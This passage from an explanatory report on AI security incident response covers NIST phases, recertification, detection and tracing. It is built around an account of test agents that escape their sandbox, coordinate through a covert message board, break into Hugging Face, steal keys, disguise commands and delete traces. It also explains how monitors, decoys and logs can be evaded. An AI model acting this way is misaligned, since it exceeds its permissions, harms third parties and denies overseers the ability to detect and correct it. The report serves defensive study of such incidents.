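# Responding to AI-involved security incidents, from detection to recertification

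## What are the phases of responding to an AI-involved security incident?

An AI-involved security incident is a breach or near-breach in which an AI system is the target, the attacker's tool or the attacker itself. Responding to one means detecting it, stopping it from spreading, removing its cause, restoring the affected systems and deciding whether they may run again. Security teams already have a standard cycle for most of this work, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST wrote it with human intruders and ordinary software in mind. It still works fairly well when the intruder or the target is an AI system, but it includes little guidance on the last step, deciding whether to restart.

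### Target, tool and actor

Attackers can target an AI system itself, for instance by corrupting its training data, copying its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or planting instructions in material it will read. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could have let an outsider extract a company's internal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected, which makes this a near-breach.

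The AI system is a tool when someone uses it to attack something else. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, and that the agent had carried out most of the attack work. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, so it can act on computers as well as write text.

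The system is the actor when it commits the breach without being told to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing.

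Responders often cannot tell what the AI's role was at the start. A Japanese guide, the AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), notes that many AI incidents first look like ordinary security incidents, and that only later analysis points to an AI system. The role determines where responders should look for the cause. A model that a criminal used as a tool may be working as its developer built it, but if the model was the actor, the cause lies with the developer, in some mix of the model, its task and the limits placed on it.

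### The standard cycle

*Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012), Revision 2 of NIST's Special Publication 800-61, set out the four phases that later frameworks for AI still use. Revision 3, which NIST (2025) finalised on 3 April, replaced it and sorted the same work under six "Functions".

| Phase in Revision 2 | What responders do | Functions in Revision 3 |
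|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Train a team, gather tools, record what normal activity looks like, secure the systems | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Work out whether an incident has happened, of what type and how large | Detect, Identify (Improvement) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Stop the spread, remove the cause, restore service | Respond, Recover, Identify (Improvement) |
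| Post-incident activity | Report the cause, the cost and the steps that would prevent a repeat | Identify (Improvement) |

The phases do not run strictly in order. A team removing malicious software from one set of machines often returns to detection to check whether other machines are infected.

The change came mostly because incidents got worse. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) notes that at the time of Revision 2, incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and teams usually finished within a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months, so an organisation that waits until an incident is over to learn from it waits too long. The six Functions come from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general framework for managing cyber risk. Govern, Identify and Protect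 cover ongoing work, such as setting policy, understanding risks and maintaining safeguards. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the incident response itself. Lessons from all six go into a category called Improvement as soon as somebody learns them. Revision 3 also leaves out most of its predecessor's how-to detail because it changes too quickly for a static document. Organisations can still use whichever model suits them.

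Containment means stopping an incident from spreading or doing further harm before the team removes its cause. NIST separates eradication, which removes the cause, from recovery, which restores service. With AI systems, it is safer to treat the two as one phase, called recovery, because the model a team wants to restore may itself be the cause.

### What AI changes

Agents act at machine speed. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* notes that a gap in a safety classifier, a filter on a model's outputs, can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees the first. Microsoft therefore wants every team to have at least one containment action it can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the cause. The 60 minutes start at the declaration, so this target doesn't limit how long an incident can go unnoticed. OpenAI concluded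 after July that safeguards must work as fast as the agents do. CyberScoop reported that, under OpenAI's new rules, staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem being detected, and work will pause automatically if the problem stays unresolved.

Nelson and colleagues already suggest that security software could quarantine malware or halt an infected container automatically, so long as human handlers can also act. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, goes further and proposes "circuit-breakers", automatic stops set up in advance, like trading halts on a stock exchange. He is writing about catastrophic loss of control, which is far more serious than the July intrusion, but the argument from speed applies to smaller incidents too.

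The same input can also produce different behaviour on different occasions. When ordinary software fails, engineers can usually reproduce the failure, install a patch and replay it to confirm that the failure has gone. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one run out of a hundred, where a run is one execution of an agent on one task from start to stop. After a repair that did nothing, a single replay will still look clean 99 per cent of the time, and a hundred independent replays will all look clean about 37 per cent of the time. Microsoft's approach is to block known bad inputs in the first hour, extend the block to related variants within a day, and fix the source over the following days or weeks. Each stage is followed by a watch period with explicit criteria for ending it, and the tests use varied inputs. Even then, investigators may never isolate one defect, because bad behaviour can arise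 from a combination of training data, later adjustments to the model, retrieved documents and the user's context.

Investigators of an ordinary intrusion collect disk images, log files and network traffic, but when an AI agent is involved, much of the evidence is in prompts, the agent's stored memory and the logs of the tools it called. Standard monitoring misses much of this evidence, and privacy settings that limit what a company records leave investigators with even less. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change themselves as they work, lists skills, permissions, workflow rules and cached plans among the places a clean-up has to reach. A hasty repair can destroy the only record of what happened. The survey recommends quarantining such material, and recording what it came from and what it led to, before deleting anything.

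Finally, there may be no human attacker. The US federal definition of an incident that NIST uses would cover such a case, since it includes any occurrence that endangers information or systems without lawful authority or that violates security policy. But every example incident that Nelson and colleagues list begins with an attacker. Some of their advice also assumes one, such as considering the type of attacker when setting priorities, or letting an intruder continue for a while to learn more. When an agent acts by itself, there is nobody outside to identify, lock out or prosecute. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the internal model that had driven the intrusion, a step with no real counterpart in a response to human intruders.

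Gruetzemacher divides loss of control into adversarial cases, in which an AI system deliberately works against human control, and accidental cases, which end once somebody breaks the connections that drive them. The July intrusion fits neither category well. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to solve their test tasks and had no wider aim of escaping control, but they also found new routes when OpenAI blocked the old ones. A team that classifies such an incident as accidental may expect a fix to last when it might not.

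### What two AI frameworks add

There is some appetite for response plans that take all this into account. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and researchers, who ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among AI security priorities for cost-effectiveness. (The same people left them out of their ten most important priorities, so the appeal is partly that they are cheap.)

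The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) keeps NIST's cycle and adds AI tasks to each part. Under Govern, an organisation decides who may put new model weights into production. Under Identify, it keeps inventories of datasets, models and prompts. Respond includes restoring a safe earlier snapshot of a model and revoking leaked keys, and Recover includes rebuilding or retraining from trusted baselines and testing the result against set thresholds before it goes live. The framework also sorts incidents into five domains (data, model, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction) and provides sample playbooks. It is practical, and strongest where an AI system is the target. Its summary contains a sample responsibility chart that makes an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline but has no entry for returning it to service.

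Japan's AI Safety Institute offers a way to judge whether a team could carry out such tasks. Its AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS) adds two measures to the standard cycle. Observability is the extent to which staff can follow a system's internal state, data flows and grounds for decision in real time, and it applies to detection and analysis. Controllability is the extent to which they can limit the effects of the system's autonomous behaviour, and it applies to containment, eradication and recovery. A team with both can find the faulty part and stop only that. A team with only observability can see the harm but cannot limit it. A team with only controllability cannot find the cause and tends to shut down far more than it needs to, and a team with neither effectively cannot manage the system. The guide attributes the old four phases to Revision 3, which describes them as the previous model,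 but this error does not affect the guide's argument.

The two documents complement each other because the coalition's is closer to a checklist and the institute's is closer to a diagnosis. Both cover the middle of the cycle more fully than its end. A team might score well on observability and controllability and still have no rule for deciding whether a stopped system is fit to run again.

### What recertification adds

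Recertification, also called reauthorisation, is a recorded decision, based on fresh evidence, that a system may run again after somebody stopped or changed it because of an incident. It is not a phase in NIST's cycle, but two outcomes near the end of recovery in Revision 3 come closest. Under RC.RP-05, staff check restored systems for signs of compromise, fix the root causes and verify the restoration before anything goes back online. Under RC.RP-06, they declare the end of recovery against set criteria and write an after-action report.

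For a web server, it is probably enough that the files match a clean copy and the hole is patched, because the server should then behave as it did before. With an agent, this can be a problem, because its earlier behavior may have caused the incident. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July 2026, after repairing an internal service that agents had compromised. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were on the public internet again on 8 July. The repair had addressed the service and the credentials but left the agents' conduct much as it was. For his more extreme cases, Gruetzemacher states the general rule that responders must remove the threat before they relax containment, because otherwise they return to the conditions in which the incident began.

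Old permission should therefore lapse when circumstances change. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) applies this principle on a small scale, to agents that repair their own failed tasks. The agent submits a recovery plan that has already passed a check. A control program rejects the plan as stale if the state of resources or permissions has changed since that check. It checks again before each operation and stops the remaining steps if one fails. Recertification applies the same principle to a whole system, usually with people making the decision.

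Something like recertification already happens under other names. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of OpenAI's research workloads are paused until they can meet a tougher security standard. This condition for restarting becomes recertification once somebody judges whether a given workload has met the standard and leaves a record that others can dispute. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* sketches such a record for the narrower job of deleting unsafe material from an agent. The record lists what the repairers checked, which tests they ran, what they could not reach and what still turned up afterwards. A user, operator or auditor can use it to reopen the case.

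### Six measures and the phases they serve

Six measures do most of the work across these phases.

| Measure | What it is | Phases it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance signals | Signatures, run identifiers and log entries give evidence of who or what produced an action or a file. | Detection and analysis, recovery, post-incident activity |
| Monitoring of the rate of spread | Responders estimate the reproduction number (R), the average number of new compromises that one compromised unit causes before its removal. | Detection and analysis, containment |
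| Sandboxes | An isolated computing environment limits what code or an agent can reach. | Preparation, containment, recertification |
| Credential rotation | Responders revoke a password, token or key and issue a new one. | Containment, recovery |
| Reproducible baselines | Staff keep a recorded state of code, weights, data, settings and behaviour that they can rebuild and compare with the present one. | Preparation, detection and analysis, recovery, recertification |
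| Independent review | People who do not answer to the organisation investigate, with access of their own to the evidence. | Post-incident activity, recertification |

Several of these measures are old. Cichonski and colleagues advised teams in 2012 to keep baselines of normal activity, clean system images and cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints that show whether a file has changed). Nelson and colleagues mention changing passwords and, in passing, sandboxes. In their usage, defenders divert an intruder into a sandbox to watch what the intruder does, which delays containment. AI developers commonly run agents in sandboxes from the start, so for them an incident may begin with an escape from the sandbox.

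Independent review is the phase with the least basis in the standard cycle. Nelson and colleagues expect outside firms to help with a response, but under contract to the organisation. After the July intrusion, OpenAI (2026) brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its findings, and worked with METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from AI, on a third-party assessment of the models' behaviour.

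Nearly all of the measures depend on preparation before the incident. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a review of research on open agent systems, argues that developers should specify recovery when they deploy an agent, and should plan for attribution, containment, revocation and repair. The review draws this guideline from patterns in the literature and does not test it. A narrower experiment in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) supports it. Two backup arrangements could both undo ordinary corruption of an agent's files, but only protected storage, which the agent could not reach, survived an attack that also destroyed the agent's backups. With that protection, restoration worked in all eight attacks the researchers tried.

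## How are incidents noticed, and why are early warnings missed?

The response to an incident can't start until someone notices that something is wrong. There were plenty of warnings in the case of the Hugging Face break-in, but most did no good. Some OpenAI staff saw parts of the problem weeks before the break-in, yet the company didn't work out that its own agents were responsible until a week after it had ended.

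### The Hugging Face case, signal by signal

The trouble began in training, two months before the intrusion. OpenAI's agents worked in separate sandboxes, but they all got software packages from a shared internal service called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's August technical report, on 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. By 26 May agents were also using it to reach the internet. Around that date an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw some forbidden internet access, but OpenAI describes no response.

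On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory while working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The next day, a security tool alerted staff to a port sweep, a systematic probe for open connections on other machines. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents had turned Artifactory into a message board and were using it to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

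It went on for another week. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory out, and on 5 July the staff restoring it found an administrator account, repositories and plug-ins that nobody had authorised. They opened a security incident, took the service offline and rebuilt it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, but the leaders running the response did not know the board existed or why it mattered.

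Agents were back on the public internet at 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC) and had a new message board by the afternoon. At 04:38 on 11 July, an agent obtained confidential configuration data from a Hugging Face production server, the first confirmed disclosure. By 16:07 agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and within a day they had administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of linked servers). The last action that investigators recovered dates from 14:14 on 13 July, according to a summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). By then Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* by the IT firm noze.

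On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public and attributed it to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. At 12:03 on 19 July, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual identity-related calls tied to Artifactory, and at 17:37 staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials they had found. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

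The timestamps give these delays:

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first reach outside hosts through Artifactory (26 May, 18:24) | OpenAI opens a security incident (5 July, 19:50) | 40 days 1 hour |
| Agents gain administrator rights over Artifactory (26 June, 20:15) | OpenAI opens a security incident (5 July, 19:50) | Just under 9 days |
| Agents regain internet access (8 July, 00:06) | First confirmed disclosure from Hugging Face (11 July, 04:38) | 3 days 4½ hours |
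| First confirmed disclosure from Hugging Face (11 July, 04:38) | OpenAI's alert (19 July, 12:03) | 8 days 7 hours |
| Last recovered action (13 July, 14:14) | OpenAI's alert (19 July, 12:03) | 5 days 22 hours |
| OpenAI's alert (19 July, 12:03) | Staff begin stopping ExploitGym (19 July, 17:37) | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The eight-day delay is worse than it looks because, by OpenAI's account, none of its detectors ever flagged the Hugging Face intrusion itself. OpenAI's alert came almost six days after that attack had ended, and the agents' later activity against OpenAI's own systems triggered it.

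The five and a half hours on 19 July also mattered, because during that time, after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a machine underneath their test environment.

*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, Reuters, 24 July) cited unnamed people who said that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI. OpenAI said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not name them, and the dates it published a month later support the main claim. One of the Reuters sources also said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. That would be serious, but the claim comes from a single anonymous person.

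### Kinds of detector

Infrastructure alerts monitor networks, machines and accounts. All three of OpenAI's alerts (the port sweep, the outage and the odd identity calls) were of this kind. They work no matter what an agent writes about itself, but they detect an effect and not its purpose. A port sweep by an agent whose task is hacking looks much like its assigned work. The alerts can also come late. The 5 July alert went off because the agents had overloaded a service, and if they had used it more sparingly, staff might have found the rogue administrator account much later. An intruder with enough access can also reach the monitoring system itself. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

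Other monitors compare what an agent does, or the traces it leaves, with what its task allows. OpenAI offers one, called auto-review, to customers of its coding product. A second model checks any action that needs elevated permissions before the action runs, so it can block the action as well as report it. OpenAI later tested auto-review on a set of runs from the incident and reports that, in preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Agents also created administrator accounts on 26 June, and a simpler check, a daily comparison of Artifactory's accounts with an approved list, would probably have exposed them the next day.

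Decoys are a cheap way to apply the same idea. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends planting fake credentials, package registries and server clusters, because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones and nobody doing legitimate work should touch them. OpenAI is adding such tripwires. In a hacking test, staff would have to place decoys well outside the assigned target, or agents doing their job would set them off.

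Chain-of-thought monitoring is the automated reading of a model's written reasoning, along with its actions, for signs of misconduct. It can detect intent, which an infrastructure alert cannot. The July agents were frank in their reasoning. One, while attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential, reasoned that this was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, recommends investing in this kind of monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warns that it may be fragile because decisions made during a model's development can affect how much its reasoning reveals.

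The recorded actions are not entirely reliable either. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, an agent had disguised which command it ran. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Both can be true, because an intact log may still show a command other than the one that ran.

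Some misconduct only becomes visible when somebody combines signals. In a monitor that checks one run at a time, the note of 12 May would have looked like an agent asking for a file. Seeing that other agents are reading and answering the notes requires comparing runs. OpenAI now plans to make unauthorised coordination between runs a trigger for escalation. The victim had the same problem. According to SANS, the agents' early probing produced signals that were each too weak to meet the threshold for escalation.

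Hugging Face did combine its signals. Its software looks for anomalies in security logs, and a language model separates probable incidents from the daily noise. According to Hugging Face, correlating the remaining signals flagged the compromise. Accounts differ on what happened next. noze reports that the separate alerts were never correlated while the attack was running. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work*, a security vendor's analysis, says that the system did correlate the events, but that the finding was not rated critical enough to wake the response team in time. The second account fits better with Hugging Face's own disclosure, in which the company credits correlation with the discovery and lists faster paging among its fixes.

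Language models also sped up the analysis. Hugging Face wanted to use them to read more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator pasting in attack commands from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It advises other defenders to vet such a model and have it ready before an incident. That seems right, since refusals come when a team has the least time to work around them.

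Finally, outsiders may notice an incident before the developer does. A developer whose agents attack somebody else should expect this, because the victim has its own detectors and good reason to look. Third parties may also see something. In *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, a threat-intelligence firm describes how its monitoring identified two public repositories where the agents were storing tools and stolen files. The uploads it recorded began at 17:01 on 11 July, nearly eight days before OpenAI's alert. Such a record works as a warning only if somebody passes it to the right company and somebody there recognises it.

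### Why a good monitor can still be mostly wrong

When misconduct is rare, as it usually is, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. OpenAI would have had this problem if it had put a sensitive monitor on everything.

The July tests give a realistic scale. Wijk and colleagues report that they launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Suppose there were 30,000 runs, and suppose a monitor flags 95 per cent of the runs that involve misconduct and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. All of these numbers except the 1,200 are invented for the example, and OpenAI's reports give no measured false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is then

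(0.95 × bad runs) ÷ (0.95 × bad runs + 0.05 × good runs).

| Bad runs out of 30,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1,140 | 1,440 | 44% |
| 30 | about 29 | about 1,500 | 2% |
| 1 | about 1 | about 1,500 | less than 0.1% |

Even at the height of the July incident, more than half of this monitor's alarms would have been false. The bottom row is the row that matters for early warning, because July's main message board started with a single agent asking for help. At that point, staff would have had to find one real alarm among 1,500. Checking them all at half an hour each would have taken 750 hours. People who face such a queue learn to assume that the next alarm is false.

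A hacking test probably makes this worse. An agent in ExploitGym is supposed to write exploits and probe software, so much of its legitimate work looks like misconduct. The advice on 27 June to let the run continue was a mistake, but an understandable one if staff were used to seeing agents do alarming things as part of the test.

One way to reduce false alarms is to require two detectors to agree. If each wrongly flags 5 per cent of good runs, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag only 0.25 per cent. With 30 bad runs, that means about 27 real alarms and 75 false ones, so about a quarter of alarms are real, compared with a fiftieth for one detector. But the errors may well not be independent. Two monitors that both flag exploit code will wrongly flag the same innocent runs. A decoy adds more than a second similar monitor, because its errors have little to do with how an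 agent writes or what code it produces.

A team can also use a monitor just to tell whether an incident is under way, which requires catching only one bad run. A much stricter monitor might flag only 20 per cent of bad runs but wrongly flag only 0.1 per cent of good ones. With 30 bad runs, it would give about 6 real alarms and 30 false ones, which one person could check in a couple of days. If the runs are independent, the chance that it misses all 30 is about one in 800. The monitor would therefore be quite good at detecting an outbreak, though it would still usually miss the first agent.

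### Would OpenAI's present monitors have caught it?

According to OpenAI's summary of the incident, its chain-of-thought monitors covered many of its large training runs and most internal use of coding agents before July, but did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI has since extended the monitors, and claims that its present system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

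The timing is easy to believe. If the breach began with the disclosure at 04:38 on 11 July, the page had to go out before 04:38 on 10 July. By then agents had had internet access for more than two days, set up the new message board, and taken control of a program run by another cloud company's customer. They had also discussed it all in writing. A good monitor would have found something in those two days.

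It is harder to tell whether OpenAI gave its system a fair test. For its review of past runs, the company improved the monitor's recall (the share of real misconduct it catches) for the types of behaviour seen in the incident. It does not say whether the system it now deploys includes those improvements. If it does, OpenAI tested the monitor on the same incident it had adjusted the monitor to catch. The result would be weak evidence of how the monitor will perform in future incidents, which OpenAI expects may look different.

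The claim also does not account for false alarms. A monitor that flagged every run would have paged the security team before the breach too. To judge the result, readers would need to know how many other pages the system would have sent that week and how many of those would have been false alarms.

An early warning can also fail to stop a run after staff have been paged. On 27 June, a detector worked and staff investigated and correctly identified the message board, but the run continued. Another page on 9 July could have had the same result.

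OpenAI's new pause rule therefore probably matters more than the monitor. Under it, responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the run continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff are still expected to make the pause themselves, although CyberScoop described it as automatic. The tools to end a run when nobody answers the page are still in development. The rule also makes false alarms more disruptive, because each one that staff cannot rule out in time halts somebody's research.

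The claim rests on OpenAI's word. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 transcripts, but confirming the claims in OpenAI's report was outside their remit, and they did not see the report before its publication. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, but does not specify whether this was one of them. An outsider could test the claim fairly easily by running a fixed version of the monitor over all the July runs and over a comparable week with no incident, then counting the alarms in both.

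### Missing signals and signals nobody acted on

Axios wrote that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Missing a warning and failing to act on one need different remedies. If no detector produced a signal, the organisation needs better monitoring. If a detector did produce a signal, or a person noticed something, and nobody acted, the organisation needs someone with a duty to respond and the authority to stop a run.

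A team at the company saw the message board in late May, and on-call staff identified it again on 27 June, but in early July the leaders responsible for detection and response still did not know about it. Because nobody declared an incident on 27 June, Microsoft's target of containing an incident within an hour of declaring it would not have helped.

The on-call staff had a duty to act, and they decided that the run could continue. OpenAI does not explain why. They seem to have lacked a rule that treats secret cooperation between agents as an incident, even when the agents are in a hacking test and nothing has broken yet. OpenAI's remedies suggest the same gap, since the company is defining which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams have to respond, and who may stop a run or approve its return. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an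 earlier response", while its summary from the same day uses "should" instead of "could".

In the week of the attack, by contrast, there was no warning to act on. OpenAI's chronology contains no alert between the restart on 7 July and 19 July. This was partly the company's choice, because it had suitable monitors but had not applied them to these evaluations. The earlier failure may also have contributed, because leaders would have had a reason to watch for another message board if they had known on 5 July that agents had built one.

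After 16 July, OpenAI had another signal, from outside the company. Hugging Face had publicly described an attack by an autonomous agent system that appeared to be built on security-research software, and OpenAI had been running autonomous agents on hacking tests that same week. Connecting the two still took four days. OpenAI's first inquiry was about its own data, which suggests that nobody was responsible for checking whether the attacker might be one of its own agents.

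Hugging Face failed mostly at escalation. Its detectors produced signals and its software probably combined them, but the alarm did not reach anyone soon enough. The intrusion ran over a weekend, and the company has since changed its paging so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. OpenAI does not blame weekend staffing in its account, and three dates are weak evidence of a pattern, but a response plan has to assume that agents will keep working through the weekend.

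The evidence suggests that people received the early warnings but did not act on them, and that a signal of the attack itself never reached OpenAI. More monitoring would have addressed the second problem, but it would have done little about 27 June, when the alert arrived, the staff understood it, and the run continued.

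## How can actions and files be traced to an AI system?

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know which model had carried it out or who was running that model. To identify an intruder, investigators need provenance signals, such as signatures, run identifiers and log entries.

Investigators have to establish which system acted, which files it made or changed, and whether they can trust the records. Answering one of these questions often doesn't answer the others. For example, a log may show which run uploaded a program but not where the program came from, and an intruder may have edited the log.

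### Tracing an action to a run

The most direct method is to give every run its own identity. The software that launches an agent creates a run identifier and records it with the model checkpoint, the task and the start time. It then issues the run a unique credential that expires when the run should end. Each service the agent contacts checks the credential and logs the run identifier. The service has to take the identifier from the credential, because an agent could put any identifier into the text of a request.

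A trace identifier lets investigators follow a request across several services. Suppose an agent asks a package server for a file, and the server fetches the file from the internet. A log at the edge of the network shows only the server's request. If the server attaches the same trace identifier to the agent's request and its own, investigators can trace its request back to the agent. In the July case, the agents reached the internet through Artifactory, so a log of outgoing traffic alone would have identified Artifactory but not any agent.

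According to OpenAI, many research workloads used the same Artifactory credential by design. This made attribution much harder. If 1,000 runs share a credential, a log entry showing that credential could have come from any of them. Investigators then have to rely on times and machine addresses, which may not help much when hundreds of runs are active at once. The agents used this shared credential to build their first message board and didn't need to exploit any flaw. In Artifactory's records, their notes would have looked like files written by an authorised user.

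OpenAI later traced many actions to particular runs, but it had the agents' transcripts. An investigator with only Artifactory's logs would have had far less evidence.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads when it rebuilt Artifactory on 5 and 6 July. On 9 July, agents obtained anonymous access tokens from the rebuilt service that were valid for a year. An anonymous token is at least as bad for attribution as a shared one, so unique credentials only help if services reject all other credentials.

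Agents can also share credentials. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board for other runs. Anything an agent did with one of them would at first look like the account owner's work. A company can reduce this problem by tying each credential to the machine it was issued for, so that a copy won't work on another machine.

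Stolen signing keys make tracing harder still, because the identity in a log entry may be whatever the intruder chose. On 13 July, agents took the key that Artifactory used to sign its access tokens, which let them make new tokens that Artifactory accepted as genuine. noze reports that they did something similar at Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Investigators relying on access logs alone might have blamed the earlier agents for this too.

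### Checking the log itself

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. In a common design, each entry includes a hash of the one before it. If somebody alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy stored in entry 501, so the forger has to rewrite every later entry as well. A forger with full control of the log could do this, but someone outside with a copy of the latest hash could detect the change, so that copy has to be kept somewhere the agents can't reach.

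The July agents gave investigators good reason to worry about this. They had administrator rights on many of the machines they used, and on 19 July, servers and storage that agents had created in OpenAI's cloud environment were deleted. OpenAI's chronology describes this as "cleanup" and places it 26 minutes before staff began stopping the runs, so the agents probably did it. noze also lists cleanup among the agents' activities at Hugging Face on 13 July.

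OpenAI also found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs to hide cheating. The attempts it observed left its monitors' logs intact, and it found little evidence that the models were trying to fool human reviewers as well as automated graders. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI could only count the attempts it found, and successful attempts would be the hardest to find.

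Even a log that nobody has altered can be wrong or incomplete. If an agent used a forged token, an append-only log will preserve the false identity. Logs are also weak evidence that something did not happen. noze reports that Hugging Face's network records rule out bulk extraction from one of its internal databases, but Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't mean that no data left. Dubach's reading is safer because records of traffic volume are much better at revealing one large transfer than many small ones.

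### Signed build attestations

Tracing a file requires a different kind of record, because the run that uploaded a file may not have created it. For ordinary software, the best developed record is a signed build attestation, which states how a particular file was made. Three projects provide most of what is needed to produce one. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets out what the attestation should prove, in-toto defines a standard format for it, and Sigstore provides tools for signing it and publishing the signature.

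The process works like this:

1. A developer sends source code to a build platform, which turns it into a finished file.
2. The platform calculates the file's hash.
3. The platform writes an attestation that identifies the file by its hash and records the source code, the platform and the build settings.
4. The platform signs the attestation. With Sigstore, it proves its identity through an identity provider, much like logging in with a company account, and doesn't have to look after a long-lived signing key.
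5. Sigstore records the signing in a public log called Rekor, where anyone can look it up.
6. Before using the file, the recipient recalculates the hash, checks the signature, and checks that the signer and the source code are the expected ones.

SLSA's build levels rank how hard the attestation is to fake. At Build Level 2, a hosted build platform signs the attestation, so faking one takes a deliberate attack. Level 3 adds strong isolation between builds and protection against tampering during a build, and is meant to withstand insiders and stolen credentials. An AI developer that runs capable agents near its build systems probably needs Level 3, because an agent with a staff member's credentials is in much the same position as a dishonest employee.

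Attestations can help stop an attack as well as explain one. SignPath's *SLSA in Enterprise Environments* argues that recipients who routinely verify them can block a malicious release even when the attacker has valid publishing credentials. SignPath sells signing products, but the reasoning is sound. An attacker with a stolen publishing password can upload a file under the right name, but can't easily get the usual build platform to attest to it. This protection is lost if recipients don't verify the attestations.

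### Signed weights and AI bills of materials

Signing matters even more for model weights than for ordinary programs. An engineer who suspects that someone has altered a program can read its source code and may find the added line, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that can't be checked this way. Google (2025) describes models as "an uninspectable collection of weights" and warns that an attacker who tampers with them can do significant damage to their users.

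Tools for signing models are fairly new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a library that signs models of any format and size. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the project, has since turned the library's signature format into a standard. The method is close to the one used for builds. According to the package description of *model-signing 1.1.1*, the signature file contains an in-toto statement, its signature and the material needed to verify that signature.

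IBM uses the library for its own models. It tells users to make sure they haven't added, removed or changed any files, and then to check that a particular IBM identity made the signature. The identity check is essential because anybody can sign a model, so a tampered model could have a valid signature from a stranger.

A signature on the finished weights doesn't record what went into them. An AI bill of materials does: it is a machine-readable list of the parts of an AI system, including its data, code and settings. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, built one that records these items among others:

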